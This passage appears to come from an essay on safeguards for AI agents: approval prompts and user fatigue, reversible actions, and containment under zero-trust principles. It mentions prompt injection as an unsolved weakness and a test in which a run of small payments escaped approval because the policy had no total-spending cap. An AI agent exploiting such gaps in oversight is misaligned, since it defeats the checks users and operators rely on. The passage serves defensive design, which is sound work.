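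There is good evidence of this fatigue. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the 93 per cent isn't an error rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives more direct evidence from 290 reports about agents working with files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

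Designers can respond by asking for approval less often. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could work without interruption, and permission requests fell by 84 per cent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. In one of its tests, a policy without a cap on total spending allowed a series of small payments without anyone's approval. A cap on the total stopped every attack of this type. The six agencies also insist that designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could choose not to ask.

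Human approval is a reasonable safeguard for a few important decisions that the person understands. It is a weak safeguard for routine work, and asking the person to approve every action can make it weaker still.

### Actions that can be undone

The last reply is to let the agent take only actions that someone can reverse. The agent can save a new version of a file without overwriting the old one, or propose a change to a program without installing it. The six agencies recommend classifying actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them, then choosing safeguards accordingly. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

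Reversibility has an advantage over approval because nobody has to spot a mistake beforehand, though someone must still notice it while the damage can be repaired. The argument for reversibility is based on reasoning and individual deployments, without measurements comparable to those for approval prompts.

It also does little for privacy. OpenAI points out that reading a confidential record changes nothing in the system, but nobody can reliably undo its disclosure. Once Bob has opened the wrong file, deleting the message doesn't undo the disclosure. The task would be reversible if the agent left a draft in the user's outbox. The user could then correct the attachment, but this brings back human approval and its limits.

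### Containment and the zero trust principle

Checks outside the model can restore zero trust for the agent's requests. Software can decide on each request separately, grant a narrow permission, and refuse the request if the evidence is insufficient. The tenets of zero trust don't require every approved request to have a good reason, and a person with valid credentials can also misuse their access.

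An employee's credential usually provides some evidence of whose wishes a request reflects, but an agent's provides much less, because anyone whose text entered the context window may have influenced the call. Even with a check outside the model, text in the window still takes effect without verification, so the model itself doesn't meet the zero trust principle.

One tenet of zero trust is to restrict the access of equipment that isn't secure enough. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models, and no developer can install a patch that removes it. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is consistent with that tenet. Containing the model is therefore an application of zero trust, even though it doesn't make the model trustworthy. For example, an assistant that can open a private drive and send mail would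 draft an email but not send it until the user had checked that Bob was getting the right document.
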